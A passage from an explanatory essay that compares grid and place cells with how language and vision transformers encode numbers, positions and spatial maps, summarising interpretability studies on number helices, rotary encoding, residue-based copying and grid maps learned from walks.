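Unlike a place cell, which is a physical cell, a count feature is partly a product of the sparse dictionary method. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a sparse dictionary can represent a curve in two ways. A few features can be active together along the whole curve, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it, like place fields. The dictionaries they examined mixed the two and often broke curves into fragments.

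Gurnee and colleagues found that the fields are not entirely arbitrary. Dictionaries of different sizes gave count features with very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line anchors them. Some features did split, however. Three covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, with one active at all line widths, one mostly on long lines and one mostly near the edge. The number and shape of the "place fields" therefore depend partly on the dictionary, though the curve and its causal role do not.

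The computation also differs, because grid cells accumulate errors until a landmark corrects them, while the attention heads attend to the newline at every token and estimate the count largely afresh, so an early error doesn't have to carry over to the rest of the line. Boundary heads also differ from boundary cells, which respond to an actual wall. The edge of a line is not in the text, so the heads detect it by comparing the current count with the lengths of earlier lines.

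Gurnee and colleagues left open how the model adapts when the line width changes within a document, which would be the closest equivalent to stretching a rat's box.

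## Repeating codes for numbers and positions in transformers

In language models, the closest counterpart to a grid module's repeating code is the way they represent written numbers. Part of this code repeats every ten, so the vectors for 3, 13, 23 and 33 have components in common. Claude's character-count curve is not a repeating code, because it ripples but never returns to its starting point.

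### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and looked for waves in the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, and the largest single component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a wave of period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens, and approximated the vector for a number *a* by

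*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · ( *a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100) )

where *C* is a table of fitted weights. Nine numbers thus stand in for several thousand. A single wave combined with a straight line traces out a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four waves a generalized helix.

Each wave works like a dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 38 + 25, the angles on the dial with period 10 are 288 and 180 degrees. They add up to 468 degrees, a full turn plus 108 degrees, which is the position of 3. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 136.8 and 90 degrees, which add up to 226.8 degrees, the position of 63.

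GPT-J appears to add in this way. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and the later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the models use the helix. They might run "12 + 25", replace the vector for 12 with the vector for 38, and measure how much the score for 63 rises. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and patching in the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21. The nine largest principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Ablating the helix directions damaged addition about as much as ablating the whole vector.

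The helix does as well as the principal components for subtraction, but worse for multiplying by 1.5 or for dividing by 5 and rounding down, so the vectors contain some structure that the helix misses. It is also unclear how the layers combine the two helices. They could use the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in the network. The evidence for a helix of the sum is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

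### Why the periods add no range

A residue code has its full range only if its periods share no factors. Four periods of about this size with no shared factors could distinguish up to about 10,000 numbers. But 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100, so two numbers with the same angle on the period-100 dial have the same angle on the other dials. The dials together therefore repeat every 100, and only the straight line separates 63 from 163. Leaving out the line in the patching test lowered the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83, as expected when both inputs are below 100.

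The short periods add precision. A step from 63 to 64 turns the period-100 dial by only 3.6 degrees, which a little noise could hide. The same step turns the period-2 dial by 180 degrees. This arrangement is closer to the nested code that Mathis and colleagues analysed, in which a coarse module covers the range and finer ones narrow the estimate. As in a residue code, though, the model can update each dial separately.

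Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the units that do this in Llama-3.1-8B. In one middle layer, 28 units (0.2% of the layer) fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept these 28 and set all the other units in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86%. When they silenced only the two period-2 units, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

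The same units handle questions about the calendar. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It also arranges the months on a circle, so it could in principle move six steps around that circle instead. Feucht and colleagues copied the activity from such questions into addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model wrote the sum, or the sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. A code that repeats every 100 would represent 14 and 114 with the same waves. The researchers suggest that the model never represents the hundreds here because the sums are always small.

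The circle of months is present at the month's token, but a probe can't reliably find it at the last token in the layer where the addition happens. The model also has trouble converting the sum into a month. On questions it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

### Waves in every model, remainders in some

Periodic number codes are widespread, but we can infer little from the waves alone. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999, before any layer has processed them. They found prominent waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and static word embeddings. They also found these waves when they replaced each vector with a single number, the token's frequency in the training text. The waves in frequency presumably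 arise because writers favour round numbers.

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and fitted linear probes to recover remainders from the number vectors. They scored each probe on a scale from 0 for chance accuracy to 100 for perfect accuracy. Guessing the last digit is right 10% of the time, so a probe that gets it right 87% of the time scores 100 × (0.87 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 86.

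| What was trained | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a simpler recurrent design), ordinary text | 78 |
| Transformer, at most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| word2vec embeddings, ordinary text | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers redrawn at random by frequency | chance |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), ordinary text | chance |

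All seven have the waves, and the LSTM's wave of period 10 is stronger than the transformer's. A wave appears whenever the average vector differs between groups such as odd and even numbers. For example, if odd numbers average 1 along some direction and even numbers average 0, a probe can tell them apart when each number lies within 0.1 of its average. If the numbers are scattered over a range of 10, the averages and the wave are the same but the probe fails. The table suggests that a transformer narrows the scatter by learning which words and which other numbers occur near each number.

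The periods come from the way people write numbers. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 could barely be read from any of these models, although periods that share no factor with 10 would extend a residue code. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, with numbers written in different bases. Base 10 produced readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced none, because 16 is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. Tokenization also affects whether the periodic code appears. The code appeared reliably in long sums, where the tokenizer cuts numbers into blocks of three digits and the model must compute each block's remainder after division by 1,000, but not when every number fitted in one token.

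A grid module's period, in contrast, seems to depend on the circuit, and nothing in the animal's surroundings has to repeat.

### A readable period that does nothing

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count rows of identical items. Most models lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items, and none got beyond 627. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, Dai and Fan found a wave of period 10 in the late-layer activity at the end of the prompt. They rotated this wave by the angle corresponding to one to nine more items. If the models used the wave to produce their answers, the last digit should have shifted by the same number. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the intended digit.

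Feucht and colleagues, by contrast, could steer Llama's sums by resetting its waves, though they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. The two results are compatible if the waves matter in the layers that do the addition but not after the model has formed its answer, which is when Dai and Fan intervened.

Some of the wrong counts look like failures of a code that repeats every 100. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct. But this model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the missing hundred could come from an error in that text. Nobody outside Google can examine the model's internal activity.

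### Rotary positional encoding

The periods in number vectors come from training. Most current language models also have periods that engineers put there, in the signal for each token's place in the text. Attention by itself ignores word order. In rotary positional encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, the model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position *m* and the key at position *n*, a pair that turns by ω per token contributes

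|*q*| |*k*| cos( (*m* − *n*)ω + φ )

to the match between them, where φ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Only the distance *m* − *n* matters, so positions 13 and 10 give the same result as positions 103 and 100.

As an example, let a head have two pairs, one turning 90 degrees per token (period 4) and the other 9 degrees (period 40). If the query and key both start as (1, 0) in each pair, the match depends on distance as follows:

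| Tokens apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow pair | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 0.99 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0 | 2 |

The fast pair distinguishes neighbouring tokens, and the slow pair distinguishes positions where the fast pair repeats, until both repeat after 40 positions. Training can shift which relative position a head matches best. For example, a head whose queries are rotated back by one position matches best with the previous token.

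Real models use many more pairs, with rates in a geometric series. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) gives the rate of pair *i* as θ^(−2*i*/*d*) and lists θ = 500,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose heads have *d* = 128 numbers, or 64 pairs. The periods therefore run from about 6 tokens to about 2.6 million, each 1.23 times the one before. The spacings of a rat's few grid modules grow in a similar way. But the model does not have to combine periods to gain range, because its slowest pairs never complete a turn within a text.

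Engineers chose these rates, so their likeness to grid modules is no evidence about what networks learn, but how trained models use them is more informative. According to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025), a few pairs become unusually large across models. The fast ones pick out exact distances, such as the previous token, and the slow ones adjust the match gradually with distance. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia (2025) found that whether a head attends by position or by content corresponds closely to the rates it uses, and that restricting which rates a head can access changes how well the model performs.

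The rates engineers chose do not seem to be the best ones. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that a small trained model with fixed rates barely uses many of its pairs, while a model that learns its rates uses every pair. *LeRoPE* (2026) let training adjust one number per pair, 32 in all, and this improved language models at every size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

### Copying by remainders

Rotary encoding changes how much attention each token receives but not the vector the token contributes. In a row of identical letters, every letter contributes the same vector, so a model copying the row has trouble stopping at the right point. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

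Guo and colleagues rotate the returned vectors instead. In their small transformer, four heads in the first layer have periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each head is designed to attend to the marker at the start of the string, and the angle of the returned vector gives the remainder when the distance from the marker is divided by the head's period. The 17th letter has the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4. To copy the next letter, the second layer attends to the token with the remainders 3, 4, 7 and 5, which is the 18th. The periods share no factors, so the code repeats only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions.

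The researchers fixed the periods, but the model had to learn to use them. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, it copied strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters correctly at least 98% of the time. Just past 5,005 letters, accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply, which is strong evidence that the model relied on the remainders. A version with the same periods applied to its queries and keys failed on every string of 2,000 letters. On strings of one repeated letter, it predicted each letter correctly but never the end of the string.

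This is the nearest match to the residue code proposed for grid cells, but it uses the full range of 5,005, leaving none spare for correcting errors.

### Rows, columns and hexagons in image transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches, often 14 rows of 14, and need a positional encoding in two dimensions. Some add a learned vector to each patch once, at the start. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates half of the pairs of vector components according to the patch's row and the other half according to its column.

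*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares trained models of both types. In a model with learned vectors, a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features found about 20 that mark position, most of them active over a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. Ablating these features reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 23%. Exchanging them among patches lowered accuracy on a standard image recognition test by 24 to 31 percentage points in the four models with learned vectors. Each band resembles one stripe of a stripe-tuned unit but doesn't repeat, so it works more like a place field along a single axis.

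The rotary models had no such features. They compute position anew in each attention layer, and removing the row rotations destroyed the row information but left most of the column information intact. When Mannes and colleagues disabled all rotations in the first six layers and then restored them, later layers recovered 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Rotations give only the distance between patches, so absolute position has to come from somewhere else, apparently from the edge of the image. Partway through the network, probes identified the row or column of border patches with 95 to 100% accuracy, but were only 14 to 56% accurate for interior patches. Grid cells also depend on walls to anchor a code that otherwise tracks only displacement.

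*Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* compares the row-and-column scheme to two sets of stripe-tuned cells at right angles. The scheme's effect on the match between two patches is the sum of a term for their horizontal distance and a term for their vertical distance. A patch far away in the same row still gets the full vertical term, so the similarity around any patch forms a cross instead of a disc.

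The paper supports the comparison by training a small network that receives coordinates but no information about movement. The network's units developed hexagonal maps when it was trained to make distances between its activity patterns match straight-line distances. They developed stripes when the target was instead distance along the two axes, as in a city of square blocks. The paper therefore proposes giving each attention head three directions, 120 degrees apart, and rotating the set by a small angle from each head to the next.

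To measure how uneven an encoding is, the researchers computed the similarity between patches at a fixed distance in 64 directions and divided its standard deviation by its mean. Averaged over distances of 1 to 16 patches, this ratio was 0.0465 for the standard scheme and 0.0056 for the new one, more than eight times lower. Using three directions without turning them between heads gave 0.0500, slightly worse than the standard scheme. The gain therefore depends on the turning, which does not come from grid cells, since the cells of one module share an orientation.

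The paper reports better recognition on five datasets, but the winning version differs between them:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard rows and columns | Three turned directions | Two turned directions | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 64.8 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 57.0 |
| Fingerprints | 96.2 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 88.5 |
| Palm prints | 78.0 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 85.5 |
| Satellite images | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
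| Retinal scans | 74.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 71.2 |

Neither new version beats the standard one on all five. Except on the palm prints, the gains are at most one percentage point, and each figure comes from a single training run. An even encoding may well help, but these results are weak evidence that hexagons help.

### A memory made of cycles

Guo and colleagues' model stops working at the product of its periods, and training cannot change this limit. In He and Wu's model, the periods are separate from the learned rule, so they can be replaced after training. The model's memory consists of three clocks. Each clock combines cycles with periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 that advance together, so it repeats after 2,310 steps. At each step, a learned controller moves each clock by up to two places or resets it, and stores a record. It can then retrieve the record it stored when a clock was last in its current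 state, or in a state up to two places away, but it never receives the clock's state.

This restriction lets a rule learned on short strings work on long ones. To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forward by one for each symbol it receives and back by one for each symbol it writes. Its next action depends only on whether it is receiving or writing symbols, the current symbol and the record it retrieves. These combine into eight possible situations, which all occur in strings of two symbols. A controller that had access to the position would encounter new values in every longer string.

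He and Wu trained the controller on 15 standard tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. Of the 30 training runs that mastered the short strings, 27 also succeeded on the long ones. By the same measure, 12 of 19 LSTM runs succeeded, all on tasks that need no growing memory, and none of 19 transformer runs did. The transformers were small, with five layers and either rotary position encoding or none.

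Replacing the cycles after training was a stricter test of the theory. If the clock repeats after *L* steps, a model reversing *n* random bits should get the first *L* right and half of the rest right by chance, for an accuracy of (*L* + ½(*n* − *L*))/*n*. With periods 3, 4 and 5, *L* is 60, so the model should get 80% of a 100-bit string right. The measured accuracies differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

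He and Wu designed the cycles, the exact matching and the rule that hides the clocks from the controller. The network learned how to move the clocks, what to record and which records to use. The design is essential, because when lookups could also return a blend of records from nearby states, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48 and 71% on every task that requires looking back. The length of the training strings also matters. Controllers trained to add binary numbers on strings of at most ten symbols handled those strings perfectly but learned a rule that failed on longer ones, while controllers trained on up to twenty symbols nearly always added correctly.

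No run mastered multiplication, square roots or sorting five kinds of symbol, the three of the 15 tasks that need more than three clocks can do at one step per symbol. When He and Wu replaced the clocks with simulated attractor rings without noise, the trained controllers gave identical output on all 1,920 test strings. A circuit like the one proposed for grid cells could therefore carry out such a rule, but nobody has yet trained a network that develops the cycles by itself.

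## Maps that language models build from described routes

The text "ab EAST cd NORTH ef WEST gh SOUTH" describes a walk around a small square, so the next word should be "ab". A transformer could predict this by working out the coordinates of each place and finding the one at the current position, much as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does. It could also learn that these four moves in this order lead back to the start. Only the first method, which uses a cognitive map, also works on unfamiliar loops.

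### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared what transformers learn from wandering and from planning. They trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on a million 4-by-4 grids of places. The places had new two-letter names in every grid, so the networks could not memorise a map.

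The foraging model learned to predict each next direction and place in random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model received a route that visited all 16 places once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to write the shortest path between them. A third model began as a copy of the shortest-path model and trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of that route.

The foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5 by 5 grids, which it had never seen. The shortest-path model was perfect on its own task but got nothing right when the route had any length other than 16 places. It succeeded 3.6% of the time when a path ran from one edge of a 5 by 5 grid to the other. The third model stayed above 97% on routes of 10 to 50 steps, but averaged 42% on 5 by 5 grids and 17% on 6 by 6 grids. The scores are not strictly comparable, because a valid next step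 may lead anywhere, while a shortest path has to be right at every step.

Linear probes recovered a place's coordinates from the foraging model with an *R*² of 0.15 in layer 1 and about 0.93 in layer 8. The probe directions for the two coordinates were nearly perpendicular. In the last two layers, activity was similar for places that allow the same moves, such as the four central places. This grouping is closer to what the network needs for its next prediction.

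To find the layer at which the network stops depending on the earlier direction words, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activity at all but the last direction word to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the place names intact. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, so by layer 8 the information must have moved from those words to other tokens. The coordinates also become most readable at layer 8, so the network probably uses them, but the researchers did not test this by changing the coordinates.

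In another experiment, the researchers did change the model's movements by copying the first layer's output at a direction word in one walk into a different walk, at a word for another direction. In 97.4% of trials the model then moved in the copied direction from the place it had already reached. The copied output therefore represents the same move anywhere on the grid, like the single matrix per step in Dorrell and Whittington's account of grid cells.

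In the two shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers moved the ablation to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these networks keep computing position from the direction words, a kind of continuous path integration, and never consolidate the route into a map. The original shortest-path model also had nearly identical activity for places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid, probably because its orderly routes allowed this shortcut.

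The foraging model's accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of the walk, about 71% after 11, and above 96% beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a simple tendency to go back the way it came and later switches to its map. But the measured bias toward reversal, 0.114 in the model's scores, makes a reversal only about 12% more likely than a typical alternative, which hardly explains perfect accuracy after two or three steps.

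### What exploration explains

The networks differed in how they were scored as well as in whether they explored or pursued goals, so exploration itself may not explain why only some of them built maps. The foraging model learned from every word of its walks, whereas the shortest-path models learned only from their answers, which were about four places long. Scoring every word penalises a network each time the walk returns to a known place and the network gets the name wrong, which rewards keeping track of position. The third model also received random walks, but only its answers were scored, and it kept its parent's method. It may have done so because of the scoring or simply because it started with that method. Training a shortest-path network from scratch on random walks, with every word scored, would help to separate these explanations.

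*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that a map can form even when every walk has a destination. Transformers with one or two layers learned to predict walks that had to reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 moves. In one version the walk ended where it began, in another it could end at either of two points, and in a third there were obstacles on the way.

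After the first attention layer, the networks' activity consisted almost entirely of the average displacement per move in each of the two dimensions and the logarithm of the number of moves. If a walker goes east, east, north and west, its average displacement is (0.25, 0.25), which after four moves puts it one place east and one north of the start. Attention computes the average by giving all earlier moves about equal weight, so it does path integration in a single operation.

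This stage was nearly the same in most of the networks regardless of the destination, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. Later layers converted it into the next-move probabilities for each version. The map also held more information than the task required. In the version with obstacles, three positions had the same options for the next move, but the activity after the first attention layer still distinguished them.

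These walkers wander under a deadline and do not take the shortest route, so they fall between the foraging and shortest-path models. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used shortest paths through an invented city 100 kilometres square with 1,024 named places. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on sentences about the city, so the model had to learn the map in its weights instead of building it from text in its prompt.

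In one stage, the sentences gave the distance and bearing between two places. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model estimated distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. The error was 2.63% when it trained on 40% of the pairs. No sentence stated a coordinate, but after training, a nonlinear probe located places it had not been fitted on with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, down from 39 kilometres before training.

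Another stage of training added shortest routes along the city's roads. For 200 places that had appeared in training routes but never as start and goal of the same route, the model wrote the exact shortest path between them 84% of the time. A copy trained only on routes, without the distances and bearings, also formed a rough map, from which a probe could recover locations to within 11 kilometres. Training on goal-directed text can therefore produce coordinates too. Unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, every route was in the same city, so each place appeared in many routes.

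Xia and colleagues then tested whether the model could use its map after a detour. They took 10,000 routes the model had got right, altered one step in each and let the model continue.

| Change to one step | Next road correct | Average distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
| A different road | 12% | 27 km |
| A different distance | 59% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

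The model recovered better when the detour ended at a point where many training routes turned. A probe could read its position during ordinary routes to within about 3 kilometres, but roads are only 1 kilometre apart, so that estimate may be too coarse to identify which roads are available. Either way, the model seems to have learned common routes in addition to a map, and it cannot plan freely from the map alone.

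### Looking for place-like units in Llama

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, looked for counterparts of place cells in Meta's Llama 3 models, which had no special training in navigation. The models had to move an agent to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid, choosing up, down, left or right at each step. Of the six prompt formats used to describe the grid, two gave coordinates, two drew the grid with characters or words, and two described it in prose. Coordinates worked best. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format and in 30% with the best of the other formats. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of trials with coordinates.

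In the 8-billion-parameter model, each format had hundreds to thousands of units per layer whose activity correlated with the agent's presence in one particular square, but no unit did so for the same square in all six formats. These units may respond to a piece of text, such as a certain pair of digits, instead of the place it describes. Place cells also remap between rooms, but the six formats described the same grid, so switching formats is more like changing the lighting in one room than moving to another.

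Some units did track broader properties in every format. Martorell found 448 for the agent's horizontal position, 258 for its vertical position and 373 for whether it was on the border. The border units are only loosely like boundary cells, because 16 of the 25 squares on a 5 by 5 grid are on the border.

Silencing the units for position did not reduce the model's success on the task (62%, against 59% for the intact model). Silencing 286 other units, whose activity predicted in every format whether a move was correct, barely reduced success (55%). Martorell concludes that the model mostly relies on units specific to each format. This was hard to test, because the units that predicted correct moves in one coordinate format made up 60% of the network, and without them the model no longer wrote coherent answers. The prompt also stated the agent's position at every step, so the model never had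 to work it out from the agent's movements.

### Position without a sense of heading

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave models a task closer to path integration. The prompt gave a starting position and a list of up to ten commands, and the model had to choose the final position from several options without writing out any steps. In another task, the model had to track only which way a person faces after turning left, right or around. In a third, it had to work out the relative position of two objects from a chain of relations between objects.

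The probes for final position reached an *R*² of about 0.4 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, according to the paper's main table, although its text gives 0.25 for one of these results. Both figures are far below the foraging model's 0.93, and the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers. For the direction a person faces, the *R*² was zero in every model and language tested, and Qwen's answers were near chance.

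A model needs a heading to follow an instruction such as "turn left and walk two blocks". Baumgartner and colleagues' networks did not need one because the routes used compass directions. In rats, head-direction cells supply the heading.

The evidence that the models use the position they encode is mixed. An and colleagues report that replacing Qwen's middle-layer activity with activity for a different position shifted its output towards that position, and that removing the most relevant features from a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy on the position task by 14.5%. But although probes decoded position from Llama about as well as from Qwen, Llama answered only 2% of these questions correctly in English. That is well below chance, so Llama probably failed to answer in the required form, but the position it encoded still did not help it answer correctly.

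The three tasks also used largely different features, with an overlap of 12 to 18%. An and colleagues take this as a difference from biological cognitive maps, because animals seem to use the same cells for several spatial tasks.

### Grids learned within a prompt

Martorell and An and colleagues both gave the models they studied explicit positions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, instead placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4 by 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the words in the order a random walk visited them. The text contained no directions and no mention of a grid. Once the model had read enough of the walk, its average activity for each word, plotted along the two main directions of variation, formed the grid.

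To measure this, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activity of neighbouring words on the grid. Suppose four words stand in a line and one number describes the activity of each. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If they are 0, 2, 1 and 3, it is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. In Llama this sum fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of valid next words improved rapidly.

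Words kept their old meanings alongside the new ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two directions in which the model's activity varied most still represented the normal weekly circle, and the next two represented the new ring.

A plot of a model's activity can show a grid even if the model does not represent two dimensions. If the activity for each word includes some of the activity for the words just before it, words that are neighbours on the grid will come to have similar activity, and the plot will form a grid. The model could then predict valid moves from a list of which word follows which. Park and colleagues showed that simple copying of pairs already seen could not explain how accuracy rose, which rules out the simplest version of this idea.

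Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, went further by hiding the grid. Each of its 16 positions had four words of one kind, such as animals or foods, and each visit to a position produced one of them at random. The researchers left certain pairs of words out of the walk, but other words from the same two positions did follow each other. Google's Gemma-2-27B still scored these unseen pairs higher than pairs from non-neighbouring positions, though by a smaller margin than for pairs it had seen. The model had evidently learned links between groups of words. It could have done this with a list of links between categories and no map, since each group shared a meaning the model already knew.

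Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested what a model can do with such a grid. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B all formed grids in their activity. The models predicted valid next words well when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the grid was at least as clear in their activity.

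In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule such as "name the word two places down", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on 4 by 4 grids and did poorly on most other layouts, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The grid was also weaker in the models' activity for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. The arrangement thus seems to be tied to the walk and to fade when the words appear in another setting.

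Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, models from 2025 that reason in writing before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout, so their difficulty was working it out from the walk.

### Navigation benchmarks

Benchmarks test navigation without examining the model's internal representations. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on mazes they had to move through step by step. At each step the model received its position, the goal, the distance to the wall in each direction and a list of the squares it had visited. OpenAI's o3 solved all mazes up to 15 by 15 and one of 30 by 30, but failed at 40 by 40. No other model solved a maze larger than 12 by 12, and every failure came from returning to the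 same square ten times, despite the list of earlier visits. The models usually solved only smaller mazes when the instructions were in Icelandic.

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the sizes are a poor guide to current models. In *Mind over Space* (2026), models had to build a map from first-person video and plan a route that a simulator then checked. Their plans got worse as routes became longer, mainly because of errors in spatial reasoning rather than perception. Training on explicit maps and landmarks improved their plans.

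### A ready-made map and a map made from the text

The relations between a grid module's cells stay fixed, so a rat brings its coordinate system to a new place and only has to anchor it. The foraging model has something similar. Its probes were fitted across many grids with different names, so the coordinate axes must be the same in each grid, and the walk supplies only the names. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine also separates a reusable structure from the details of each environment. But the foraging model was trained only on small grids, and it learned its axes from a million of them.

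Researchers have not yet found anything comparable in pretrained models. Park and colleagues computed the main directions of activity separately for each arrangement of words, so their results do not show whether Llama would use the same axes for a second grid. Fitting a probe on one set of words and testing it on another could show this. The shape of Llama's map depends on the walk. Words in the middle of the grid, which a random walk visits more often, lay further apart in the model's activity than words near the edge.

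A rat's place cells can return to their old arrangement when the animal goes back to a familiar room, whereas a map that a language model builds from a prompt is lost once the prompt is gone. Xia and colleagues stored theirs permanently, but this took a lot of training, and the model lost some of its general language ability.

The transformers' maps are clear partly because attention gives every layer access to the whole route. A grid module instead has to carry its position forward from moment to moment. The grid-walker study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which have the same restriction, and they predicted the walks as well as the transformers did. Probes could also read the coordinates from the recurrent networks' activity, but the coordinates were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage.
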